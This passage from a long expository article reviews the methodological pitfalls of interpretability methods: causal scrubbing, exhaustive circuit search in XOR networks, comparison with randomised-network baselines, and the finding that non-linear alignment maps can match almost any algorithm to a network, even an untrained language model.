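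The team acknowledged this after publication but still considered the explanation meaningful. Because the scrubbed network is as confident as the original and the loss punishes confident mistakes heavily, they expected that adjusting its confidence would make it much better than a constant guess. The accuracy figures give some support for this, since the network scrubbed under the full hypothesis is right 82 per cent of the time, and always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74 per cent of the time.

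A control experiment was less encouraging. The team took a version that recovered 88 per cent and replaced the averaging head's signal to the count heads with its signal from a random string. The score fell only to 84 per cent, so their claim about what this signal carries accounted for just four percentage points.

Chan and colleagues also tested the usual account of induction, in which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. In a two-layer language model, the simplest version recovered 35 per cent of the loss. They raised this to 86 per cent largely by letting information travel along more paths, for example by allowing the model to match three consecutive tokens instead of one. Changes like this reduce the number of swaps the hypothesis permits, so the score rose partly because the hypothesis became less demanding.

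### Errors that cancel

Causal scrubbing normally compares average losses, so a false hypothesis can pass if its swaps lower the loss on some inputs and raise it on others. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* demonstrates this with a program that should add up a list of numbers but always gives an answer 2 too high. The last number in each list is 1 or −1, with equal probability. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores this last number.

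Under this hypothesis we may replace the last number at random:

- half the time the replacement is the same, and the error is still 2;
- a quarter of the time −1 replaces 1, which lowers the answer by 2 and makes it correct;
- a quarter of the time 1 replaces −1, which raises the answer by 2 and makes the error 4.

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100 per cent of the loss. Looking at each input separately would expose the mistake. Squaring the errors before averaging them would also expose it, because the swaps would then raise the average from 4 to 6. Errors can cancel only if the original model makes mistakes that a swap can correct, so cancellation is a greater danger with models that perform poorly.

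One remedy is to compare the scrubbed network's output with the original's on every input. The appendix argues against this because some of a network's behaviour is noise, which a researcher explaining its average performance shouldn't have to account for. But as a commenter on *Practical Pitfalls* objected, a mechanism that looks like noise on one set of inputs may matter on another. Reporting both the per-input and the average comparison would at least show how much behaviour the average leaves out.

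### False hypotheses that raise the score

Swaps can also give the network information that it doesn't have. In the appendix's example, a model is asked to guess a bit (0 or 1) that it cannot work out. A correct guess scores 2 in easy rounds and 10 in hard ones, while a wrong guess scores −1 in easy rounds and −20 in hard ones. "I don't know" always scores 0. The model guesses in easy rounds and answers "I don't know" in hard ones, averaging 0.25 per round.

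Suppose someone claims that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. For a hard round whose answer is 1, we may then substitute any hard round whose answer is 1, or any easy round in which the model guesses 1. Half the substitutes are easy rounds, and in all of these the model's guess matches the answer we need. The average payoff rises to about 2.63, more than ten times the real model's average, because we used the correct answer to choose the substitutes.

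The team divided the signal entering the bracket checker's depth head into several parts and drew each part from a different string. This tested a more specific hypothesis than the one that recovered 77 per cent, yet it recovered 84 per cent. The team concluded that the improvement wasn't legitimate, because mixing the parts had diluted signals that wrongly suggested an unbalanced string.

### Critics who add detail

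The proposed solution is to let a critic add details to the hypothesis and see whether the score changes. A swap must then preserve the added details and also be allowed by the original hypothesis. If the score changes a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important. In the guessing game, a critic can add that the difficulty of the round matters, which brings the average payoff back to 0.25. For the bracket checker, a critic can require all parts of the signal to come from the same string, which returns the score to 77 per cent.

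This kind of critic can't expose the false hypothesis about the adding program. Whatever detail the critic adds, swaps from 1 to −1 remain exactly as common as swaps from −1 to 1, so the average error is always 2. A critic who could choose the replacements would expose the hypothesis by always using 1, which raises the average error to 3. The choice of swaps is therefore part of what we are testing. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes the same point about interventions in general, and recommends stating how the researcher chose them and reporting a confidence interval with the score.

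A critic also can't challenge the hypothesis that everything matters, because that hypothesis allows no swaps to restrict. The appendix suggests limiting how much a hypothesis may reduce the freedom to swap, measured by entropy. In the verb example, treating nothing as important leaves 2 bits of freedom, and the singular-or-plural hypothesis removes one of them. A limit of 1 bit would allow that hypothesis and exclude "everything matters", which removes both. The authors hadn't worked out how to set such a limit, and they had no solution for cases where the critic needs to divide the network into parts that don't fit the original graph.

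### Use since 2022

Causal scrubbing helped make resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation, according to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026). Barez and colleagues describe causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to check causal claims about circuits. But one author of the original post later commented that few people had built on the work, partly because the method is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. The poor scores had helped persuade the Redwood team to give up interpretability research. Another researcher replied that the method had worked well on several very small models, including one that does modular arithmetic.

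In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models with mostly zero weights to make their circuits easier to follow. They tested these circuits with mean ablation. In early experiments, replacing the supposedly irrelevant activations with random ones was a much harder test to pass. They say their circuits aren't fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, and that full confidence would require some version of it.

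One circuit that Gao and colleagues traced determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, estimates the depth by averaging over the text so far instead of counting, as the 2022 bracket checker does, and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues inferred that unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment would raise the average and that a very long list would dilute it. Both kinds of input made the model choose the wrong ending. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, whose circuits the researchers hadn't traced.

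## Small logic networks: many explanations that pass the same tests

The Redwood team tested a handful of hypotheses about the bracket checker, and several scored well. They couldn't test every hypothesis, because even that small transformer has too many parts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough for a computer to try every circuit and every interpretation of it. They found that in almost every network, many explanations passed the usual tests.

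### Every explanation of an XOR network

Their main example is a network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), a logic function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and only 18 connections. A full explanation consists of a circuit and an interpretation. The interpretation assigns a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in the circuit, and specifies which of the neuron's activations count as 0 and which as 1.

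Researchers who start with the circuit look for a part of the network that gives the same answers as the whole, then look for logic gates that fit its neurons. Méloux and colleagues accepted a circuit only if it agreed with the network on every input. They accepted a gate only if running the neuron and then translating its activation into 0 or 1 gave the same result as translating the neuron's inputs first and then applying the gate.

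Researchers who start with an algorithm write down a formula for XOR, then look for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a match, they replace those neurons' activations with the ones from another input and make the same swap in the formula. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the formula give the same output. Méloux and colleagues accepted only matches with a perfect score of 1.

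Starting with circuits, they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each had about 536 acceptable interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Starting with algorithms, they tried only two formulas:

- (A or B) and not (A and B);
- (A and not B) or (B and not A).

Both passed, and there were 159 perfect ways to match them to neurons. A second network had only 59 perfect circuits but 114,230 interpretations.

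One neuron can have several interpretations because we choose how to translate its activations into logical values. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count everything above 0.5 as 1, the neuron computes OR, and a later neuron must then exclude the case where both inputs are 1. If we count only values between 0.5 and 1.5 as 1, the neuron computes XOR, and later neurons pass the result on. The two interpretations place the XOR computation at different points in the network, although the activations are identical.

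### Larger networks, more tasks and smaller explanations

The number of explanations grew quickly as Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when they started with circuits, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to about 3,700 when they started with algorithms. They also found 3,209 circuits in a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images.

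By contrast, the counts fell when a network was trained on more logic functions at once, from one up to four, perhaps because networks that compute more functions have fewer unused neurons. Language models learn many tasks, so the problem may be less severe in them than in networks that learn only XOR. But language models are also far larger, and nobody can search one exhaustively to find out whether size or the number of tasks matters more.

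Requiring explanations to be minimal doesn't solve the problem. The 159 matches in the XOR network were already minimal. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had only one minimal match, and none had only one interpretation.

A simple example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false discoveries in the field, helps explain why. A network has one input, which is 0 or 1. Neurons A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. We test a circuit by setting every neuron outside it to 0. The last two columns of the table give each circuit's prediction when the input is 0 and we force one neuron to 1. The real network outputs 1 in both cases.

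| Circuit | Faithful? | Output if A is forced to 1 | Output if B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither neuron | no | 0 | 0 |
| A | yes | 1 | 0 |
| B | yes | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | yes | 1 | 1 |

Three circuits are faithful, and two of them are minimal. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any simplicity measure that treats the neurons alike rates the two minimal circuits equally. Both also mispredict the result of one of the interventions. Only the larger circuit predicts every case correctly, so we can identify a unique explanation with the extra experiments but not with minimality.

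We know which interventions to try in this example. Finding the right one is much harder in a large network, where a backup route may work only on certain inputs. The 159 matches had already passed one kind of intervention, because Méloux and colleagues tested them by swapping values. But each test swapped values only in the neurons included in that match, so swapping values in other neurons might still rule some matches out.

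### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Philosophers often accept several explanations of one event, such as the ion-flow and channel-protein accounts of the nerve impulse. Méloux and colleagues deliberately excluded this harmless kind of variety by comparing only explanations of the same behaviour in the same network, all in terms of logic gates. If one person says that a certain neuron computes OR and another says that it computes XOR, they seem to disagree about how the network works.

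Méloux and colleagues think interpretability researchers often assume that an explanation is unique. They connect this to a human preference for a single coherent account, since conflicting explanations leave us feeling that we haven't understood. Anyone who believes that a network really runs one particular algorithm also needs evidence that rules out other algorithms.

The pragmatic reply is that an explanation only has to help us predict and control the network, so it doesn't matter that thousands pass as long as the one we use gives the right answers. Méloux and colleagues don't choose between the two positions. They suggest that people who need a unique explanation should adopt stricter criteria or check an explanation in several complementary ways.

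The pragmatic reply is reasonable when the competing explanations predict the same results for every intervention we plan to make, but circuits A and B in the table do not. Someone who believed in circuit A would expect disabling neuron A to switch off the output, but it wouldn't, because B still works. So even a pragmatist has to specify which interventions matter and check that the explanation predicts their results.

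### When two explanations are really one

The counts also depend on what makes two explanations different. Méloux and colleagues treat explanations as different if their circuits or their mappings from activations to values differ. By that definition, we can create a new explanation by swapping the labels 0 and 1 on a hidden neuron, which turns OR into NOR ("not or"), and adjusting the next gate to match. Most people would call this the same explanation in different notation.

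Sun and Toneva avoid this by defining two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Swapping labels makes no difference under this definition, because any network that fits one labelling fits the other.

The two XOR formulas, however, remain different. A network could have only two hidden neurons, one computing "A and not B" and the other "B and not A". Both neurons are 0 when the inputs are both 0 and when they are both 1. They therefore don't determine "A or B", which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. This network implements one formula but not the other, so the formulas aren't equivalent, even though Méloux and colleagues' trained network passed the test for both. Some of the 45,543 explanations may be duplicates, but relabelling can't account for the conflict between these two formulas.

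Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from a sample. They start with two models and create variants of each by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's internal activations are more similar to its own variant's or to the other model's. Activations count as similar if a linear transformation can turn one set into the other. The score is 0 if the model's own variant is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, which means the method can't distinguish the models.

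Sun and Toneva tested this on six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two look for duplicates. With 100 networks for each program, the average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between a sorting program and a duplicate-finding one. The score can therefore detect similar algorithms as well as identical ones.

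They also applied the method to the name-prediction task, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in GPT-2 and in Pythia, another family of language models. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This fits the earlier findings, but the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could make their activations less similar even if they used the same algorithm. A useful control would be a task that both families are known to solve in the same way. The method also needs a starting circuit to determine which components researchers can alter, and there may be many circuits to choose from.

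### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for competing circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five words again, and the model had to predict the target. There were five conditions. In four, all the words came from a single frequency band in the training data, from fairly rare to very common, and the fifth mixed the bands. The task was the same in every condition, so a difference between circuits might mean that the model handles rare words by a different mechanism.

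They ran the search method ACDC three times for each condition in each model, using different words each time, and obtained 75 circuits. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges they shared by the number that appeared in either. Average overlaps ranged from 0.37 in the largest model to 0.79 in the smallest. In four of the five models, the circuits for rarer words were larger.

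Most of this variation has little to do with word frequency. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.032 at most. In the largest model, 21 to 27 per cent of the edges found for a band appeared in all three searches. Yet a circuit found with one set of words did as well on the other sets from the same band.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differing edges did anything specific to their band. They added the edges found in only one condition to those common to all five. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other conditions was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the condition the added edges came from. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The shared edges included most of a well-known copying mechanism,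 in which one head records which word came before each position and another uses that record to find the earlier sequence and copy what followed it.

They also moved activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output then matched the prompt that supplied the activations at least 94 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they reported the layer where the swap worked best, which was near the end of the network in most models. By that layer, the model may already have found the word to copy, so the swap could transfer the answer regardless of how the model found it.

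A control experiment gives better evidence that the method can detect two mechanisms when they exist, at least in small models with a clear division between them. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six of them, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Edges specific to one mechanism gave no benefit on the other, and circuits for different mechanisms overlapped by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same mechanism. The method could still miss a difference within a component, or one that depends on a word's position, because it either kept or removed each edge at all positions.

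A smaller experiment on verb agreement had similar results. The prompts included "The curtains near the scaffold", which calls for *are*. Edges specific to one frequency band were 94 to 99 per cent as helpful on the other bands. The two groups of agreement circuits that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2 small might therefore share a mechanism too, despite sharing almost no edges. To find out, a researcher would need to test each group's circuits on the other group's sentences.

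### Testing edges or whole components

A circuit can also look more complete than it is if researchers test it too coarsely. In an edge-level test, only the chosen edges carry their normal signals. In the coarser source-level test, any component with at least one chosen edge sends its normal signal along all its outgoing edges, including those the search removed.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two tests on the edges common to all five conditions. The source-level test gave a higher accuracy, by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. In the largest model, accuracy went from about 0.12 to about 0.97, so a badly incomplete set of edges appeared almost perfect. The source-level test is also coarser, and cannot distinguish two circuits that use different edges from the same components.

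Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level tests as the main measure. That is right for claims about edges, but a source-level test is fair if the claim is only about which components matter. It is a mistake to publish a detailed diagram of edges and support it with a score that ignores most of the detail.

### Random edges as a baseline

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of the 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. As with the random circuits in GPT-2, this test is very easy to pass. The random edges didn't even have to form a connected path from input to output.

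In the largest model, the circuits contained about 2.8 per cent of the edges on average. The copying mechanism needs at least three connected edges: from the input to the head that records the previous word, from that head to the one that copies, and from there to the output. The chance that a random set of edges includes any particular route like this is about 0.028³, or 1 in 46,000. Even EAP-IG, a serious search method, recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the four larger models' accuracy with circuits of this size. Because ACDC's circuits beat random edges, we know ACDC found something relevant to copying, but this comparison can't show that one of the 75 circuits is better than another.

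Testing a circuit on the other conditions is more informative because it is then compared with circuits that also work. Another option is to run the same search method on a randomised network.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the photographs. The researchers had tested so many spots that some matched by chance, and they had deliberately not corrected for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from interpretability, where many methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues also found explanations in untrained logic networks, and a later theorem extends the problem to causal abstraction in general.

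One of the paper's experiments uses a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. Here the probe predicted whether a film review was positive or negative from the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes on the trained model did much better than guessing at every layer, but not reliably better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still gives different words different activations, so the probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews.

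*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a standard test for this. The researcher applies the same method to B randomised networks and counts how many of them score at least as high as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks scores as high as the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. The test also shows that a circuit containing the whole network is uninformative, which a comparison with equal-size random circuits can't do. A random network's complete graph is perfectly faithful to that network, so all 100 match the trained network's score and p is 101/101, or 1.

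Which parts of a network to randomise depends on the claim being tested. To find out whether a model's layers compute the locations of places, a researcher can randomise the layers but keep the embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each word. In a Pythia model, a probe using only the embeddings could explain about 45 per cent of the variation in places' coordinates. A researcher who compared the probe's results only with guessing would have attributed to the layers information that was already in the embeddings.

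Comparison with random networks still can't choose between explanations that fit equally well. All 85 perfect circuits in the XOR network have the same score, so they would all get the same value of p. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers first state which questions about the network they want to answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error over those questions:

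L(e) = average of D(network's answer, answer according to e)

D is the chosen measure of error, and the best explanation has the lowest L. For the network with neurons A and B, three circuits have no error when the only question is about the network's normal output. Adding questions about what happens when someone forces a neuron to 1 leaves only the circuit with both neurons. When at least one candidate fits every question without error, adding questions cannot increase the number of explanations with no error. If several still fit, the paper recommends reporting all of them, with a measure of uncertainty, instead of whichever one the search returned.

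## Untrained language models that appear to run an algorithm

In the small XOR networks, one neuron could count as an OR gate or an XOR gate, depending on how we translated its activations into 0s and 1s. Researchers who study larger networks have far more freedom of this kind, because they often re-describe a whole layer of activations before looking for an algorithm's variables in it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found re-descriptions that made untrained language models with random weights appear to run a name-prediction algorithm perfectly.

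### When a network and an algorithm match

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains causal abstraction using a puzzle from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The answer is "yes" for two circles beside two stars, and for a circle and a square beside a star and a moon, but "no" for two circles beside a star and a moon. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but nobody has shown that pigeons can.

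If we write the four objects A1 to A4 as 0s and 1s, a simple algorithm solves the puzzle:

- B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are the same, and 0 otherwise;
- B2 is 1 if A3 and A4 are the same, and 0 otherwise;
- C, the answer, is 1 (yes) if B1 and B2 are the same, and 0 (no) otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues also give a small neural network for the task. It uses ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers alone. With inputs x1 to x4, the network computes:

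- first layer: h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3);
- second layer: k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), k3 = h1 + h2, k4 = h3 + h4;
- output: y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99k3 − 0.99k4).

An output of 0 means yes, and anything above 0 means no. We can check two inputs by hand.

| Input | First layer | Second layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
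| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | ReLU(−1.98) = 0 | yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | ReLU(1 − 0.99) = 0.01 | no |

Both answers are right. If the minus signs in front of 0.99 were plus signs, the first input would give 1.98, and the network would wrongly output no.

To match the network to the algorithm, we let h1 and h2 stand for B1. B1 is 1 if they are equal, which happens only when both are 0. h3 and h4 stand for B2 in the same way. Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to the second layer, so we ignore it.

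The two must also agree after interventions. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that the translation covers,

translation(network's state after the intervention) = algorithm's state after the matching intervention

For example, we can run the network on the input 1, 0, 1, 0 but replace h1 and h2 with their values on the input 1, 1, 1, 0, which are both 0. The second layer becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, and the answer changes from yes to no. In the algorithm, the same swap changes B1 from 0 to 1 while B2 stays at 0, so the answer also changes from yes to no.

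This kind of swap, called an interchange intervention, is the same operation as activation patching, except that we use an algorithm to predict the result. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. If the network starts by adding the first two, we should be able to run it on 1, 2, 3, replace its partial sum with the one from a run on 4, 5, 6, and get 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They used such swaps on two networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another. The network that did well at the task partly followed a step-by-step logical algorithm, but they found no sign of that algorithm in the one that did badly.

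### Alignment maps

In the hand-built network, each of the algorithm's variables has its own neurons. Training rarely produces such a clean separation. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the same-or-different task, no group of neurons behaved like B1 or B2, but rotating the layer's activations revealed the variables.

An invented example shows why re-describing activations can be legitimate. Suppose a network needs two numbers, a and b, and stores a + b in one neuron and a − b in another. If a is 1 and b is 2, the neurons hold 3 and −1, and neither holds a. To replace a with 5, we recover a and b from the neurons, change a, and convert back, which sets the neurons to 7 and 3. Changing either neuron alone would have changed both a and b.

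An alignment map does this conversion for a whole layer. It has to be invertible, so that we can always convert back. To swap a variable between a base input and a source input, we follow four steps:

1. Run the network on both inputs and record the layer's activations.
2. Apply the alignment map to both sets of activations.
3. Copy the coordinates that stand for the variable from the source to the base.
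4. Convert the result back into activations and let the network finish its run on the base input.

If the map is a rotation, the swap has a simple formula:

new activations = base − P(base) + P(source)

P keeps only the part of the activations that lies along the directions assigned to the variable. The formula therefore replaces the variable's value in the base run with the source's value.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the map by training it. The method performs many swaps and gradually adjusts the map so that the network's outputs move closer to what the algorithm predicts, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Researchers then test the map on new swaps and report its interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that produce the result the algorithm predicts. When a task has two possible answers, guessing gets about 50 per cent, so a score of 50 per cent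 is no evidence for the algorithm.

### How a map can supply a missing link

Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit for the same puzzle, with two internal variables. D1 is 1 if the first two objects match. D2 is the final answer, computed directly from all four objects, and the output copies D2. Nothing uses D1, so changing D1 alone never affects the answer.

We can still re-describe this circuit so that it appears to run the original algorithm. We set B1 equal to D1, and set B2 to 1 when D1 and D2 are equal and to 0 otherwise. B2 then always has the value the algorithm gives it. The re-description is also invertible, because D2 is 1 exactly when B1 and B2 are equal.

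Suppose all four objects are the same, so that D1, D2, B1 and B2 are all 1 and the answer is yes. We replace B1 with 0, its value for an input whose first pair of objects differ. Converting back gives D1 = 0 and D2 = 0, so the answer becomes no, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap of B1 or B2 also produces the answer the algorithm predicts, so the interchange intervention accuracy is perfect.

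The swap worked because converting back also changed D2, which the output copies. In the circuit itself, D1 does not affect the output. The map linked D1 to the output, and the accuracy score does not show this.

### The any-algorithm theorem

Sutter and colleagues proved that a suitable map exists for almost any network and any algorithm for the task it performs. Their theorem has five assumptions:

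- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could put them in a numbered list, even an endless one. This is true of all finite texts and of digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that makes the network give it as the clear winner.
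- The network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild for a modern language model. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability 1, if we ignore numerical rounding. The third can fail in theory, since some models can never rank certain tokens first, but this seems to be rare.

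The theorem covers some absurd algorithms that nobody thinks a language model uses, such as this invented one for verb agreement. It first finds E, which is true if the noun has an even number of letters. Without using E, it then finds F, which is true if the noun is plural or has an even number of letters, but not both. It writes *are* if exactly one of E and F is true, and *is* otherwise. The letter count cancels out, so the algorithm always chooses the right verb. For "parents", which has seven letters, E is false and F is true, so it writes *are*. If we replace E with its value for "cousin", which has six letters, E becomes true while F stays true, and the algorithm writes *is*. Under some alignment map, a model that meets the theorem's assumptions responds to such swaps exactly as this algorithm does.

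The proof constructs the map in two stages, starting with the activations that the network reaches on real inputs. There are only countably many of these, while the real numbers are uncountable, so we can give every pattern of activations its own number and write a version of that number on every coordinate. Suppose the number for "The parents" is 17. The coordinates for E and F and a spare coordinate then all hold 17 for that input. Anyone who sees 17 can look up the sentence and calculate E, F or anything else about it.

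The other stage deals with the mixtures that swaps create. If we take E from "The cousin", its coordinate holds 42 while the others still hold 17. No real input produces this combination, so we can choose which activations it converts back into. We look up both sentences, work out that the algorithm would write *is*, and choose activations that make the model write *is*. Slightly changing those activations leaves the answer the same, so there are uncountably many to choose from. We can therefore use different activations each time, which keeps the map invertible.

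A map built this way is a lookup table of the algorithm's output for every possible swap. It works as long as, for each answer, some pattern of activations after a swap makes the network produce that answer. Perfect interchange intervention accuracy is therefore no evidence about how the network works if the map can be any invertible function.

### How well trained maps do

A map may exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn maps with DAS. They compared three kinds of map. The simplest only selected individual neurons, the linear maps could rotate or reflect the activations, and the non-linear maps were invertible neural networks whose size they could vary.

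The experiments started with a network that solves the same-or-different task almost perfectly. It has three layers of 16 neurons, and each object consists of four numbers. Each map was trained on 1.28 million swaps and tested on 10,000 new ones. With linear maps, the algorithm that makes both comparisons scored much lower in the third layer than in the first two. With non-linear maps, it scored nearly 100 per cent in all three. The results followed the same pattern for an algorithm that stores only the first comparison.

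For an algorithm that stores the first object itself and leaves all the comparisons to the end, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason training had not found it. The non-linear map could memorise the answers to 1,000 training swaps, getting more than 99 per cent of them right. It could not memorise 1.28 million, and never got more than 55 per cent right, even on the swaps it had trained on.

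The network had also made the table harder to learn. By the third layer, inputs with the same results on both comparisons could be as little as 0.0003 apart, whereas the closest inputs with different results were about 0.015 apart. The details of the first object remained only as tiny differences. This limits what trained maps can do, although a larger map might overcome it.

Sutter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with random weights. In the best of five runs, the most powerful map still reached more than 80 per cent in the first layer for the algorithm with both comparisons. As they trained the network, simpler maps gradually caught up.

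Sutter and colleagues also studied networks whose algorithm they knew. The task was to decide whether the first and second of three pairs both match, or the second and third both match. One algorithm computes these two results and accepts if either is true. Another accepts if the second pair matches and at least one of the other two does. They trained some networks to use the first algorithm and some to use the second.

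| Algorithm the network learned | Linear map, that algorithm | Linear map, the other algorithm | Non-linear map, the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| two results, accept either | about 100% | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| two checks, require both | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% |

The researchers could identify the right algorithm with linear maps, but couldn't tell the two apart with non-linear maps. This comparison favours linear maps because the researchers had trained each network to store the algorithm's variables in separate neurons. It shows that a non-linear map can produce a false match, but it doesn't show that a linear map will find every true match.

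### Perfect scores on untrained language models

For the language models, Sutter and colleagues used the name-prediction task on which Wang and colleagues had found their 26-head circuit. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, the order of the names. In "A and B … A gave it to", the order is ABAB and the answer is B. In "A and B … B gave it to", the order is ABBA and the answer is A. A swap takes the order from one sentence and the names from another. Only the two names count as possible answers.

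Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. When the models had random weights, a non-linear map aligned the algorithm with all four at 100 per cent accuracy. The 31- and 70-million-parameter models never learn the task, but the algorithm could also be aligned with them after training, less accurately than before. They suspect that late in training these small models' activations bunch together in a few directions, which makes it harder for a map to extract the necessary information.

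The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of its training, but the largest map was almost perfect at every stage, including before the first step. Linear maps followed the model's progress much more closely. The result for untrained models didn't always hold. In one of five other versions of this model, even a non-linear map failed, perhaps because the researchers hadn't tuned the map's training.

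The theorem doesn't cover these models because it assumes that the network solves the task. Without that assumption, the network and the algorithm disagree when no activations are swapped. No invertible map can fix this, since applying the map and then its inverse leaves the activations unchanged. But interchange intervention accuracy counts only runs with swaps, and in those runs the map can insert the right answer. Researchers should therefore report the model's ordinary accuracy beside its interchange intervention accuracy. A large gap between the two, as in the untrained models, is a clear warning that the map is solving the task.

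*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing a trained model with randomised copies. That comparison would also reveal the problem, because most of the untrained copies would score 100 per cent too.

### New names

The test sentences in those experiments were new, but they used names that had also appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran another test on the 410-million-parameter model, training the map on one set of names and testing it on a completely different set. The non-linear map now failed on the untrained model but was still perfect on the trained one, where the linear map did reasonably well.

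The map worked in the trained model even for names it had not been trained on, so the model must represent the order of the names in a similar way whatever the names are. In the untrained model, the map had apparently learned separate rules for particular names, much like the table of answers in the proof. This difference is the study's best evidence that a trained model has something an untrained one lacks.

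This doesn't show that the model uses this representation to choose its answer. The re-description of the circuit with D1 and D2 works for every possible input, because the rule that adds the missing link is short and general. Testing a map on new inputs can reveal memorised answers, but not a simple rule that connects an unused variable to the output.

### Rocks, walls and computers

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised this problem for ordinary objects. They argued that on a simple theory of computation, such objects run programs that nobody would think they run. On this theory, an object runs a program if we can match the object's states to the program's states so that they occur in the right order. For example, suppose a rock warms from 10 to 13 degrees, and a program alternates between states P and Q. If we label 10 and 12 degrees "P" and 11 and 13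 degrees "Q", then on this theory the rock has run the program.

David Chalmers replied with a stricter theory. He describes a program's state as a list of components, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the object. The causal relations among those parts must also match the relations among the components, including what would have happened if a part had been in a different state. The rock fails this test because we chose its labels to fit one morning's temperatures, and we can't use them to predict what it would have done otherwise.

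Geiger and colleagues point out that the any-algorithm theorem revives the problem in a stronger form. Its maps give each variable its own coordinates, let us change one variable without disturbing the others, and guarantee the right output after every swap, so they seem to satisfy the causal requirements that were supposed to exclude the rock. But the theorem is about networks that already solve the task, so it doesn't show that a rock is a computer.

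### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion but deny that every implementation is a good explanation. They define implementation relative to a set of permitted maps, and they're willing to permit every invertible map. On that definition, a network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They point out that an interventionist has little reason to object, because we can use the map to work out how to produce any result that the algorithm predicts.

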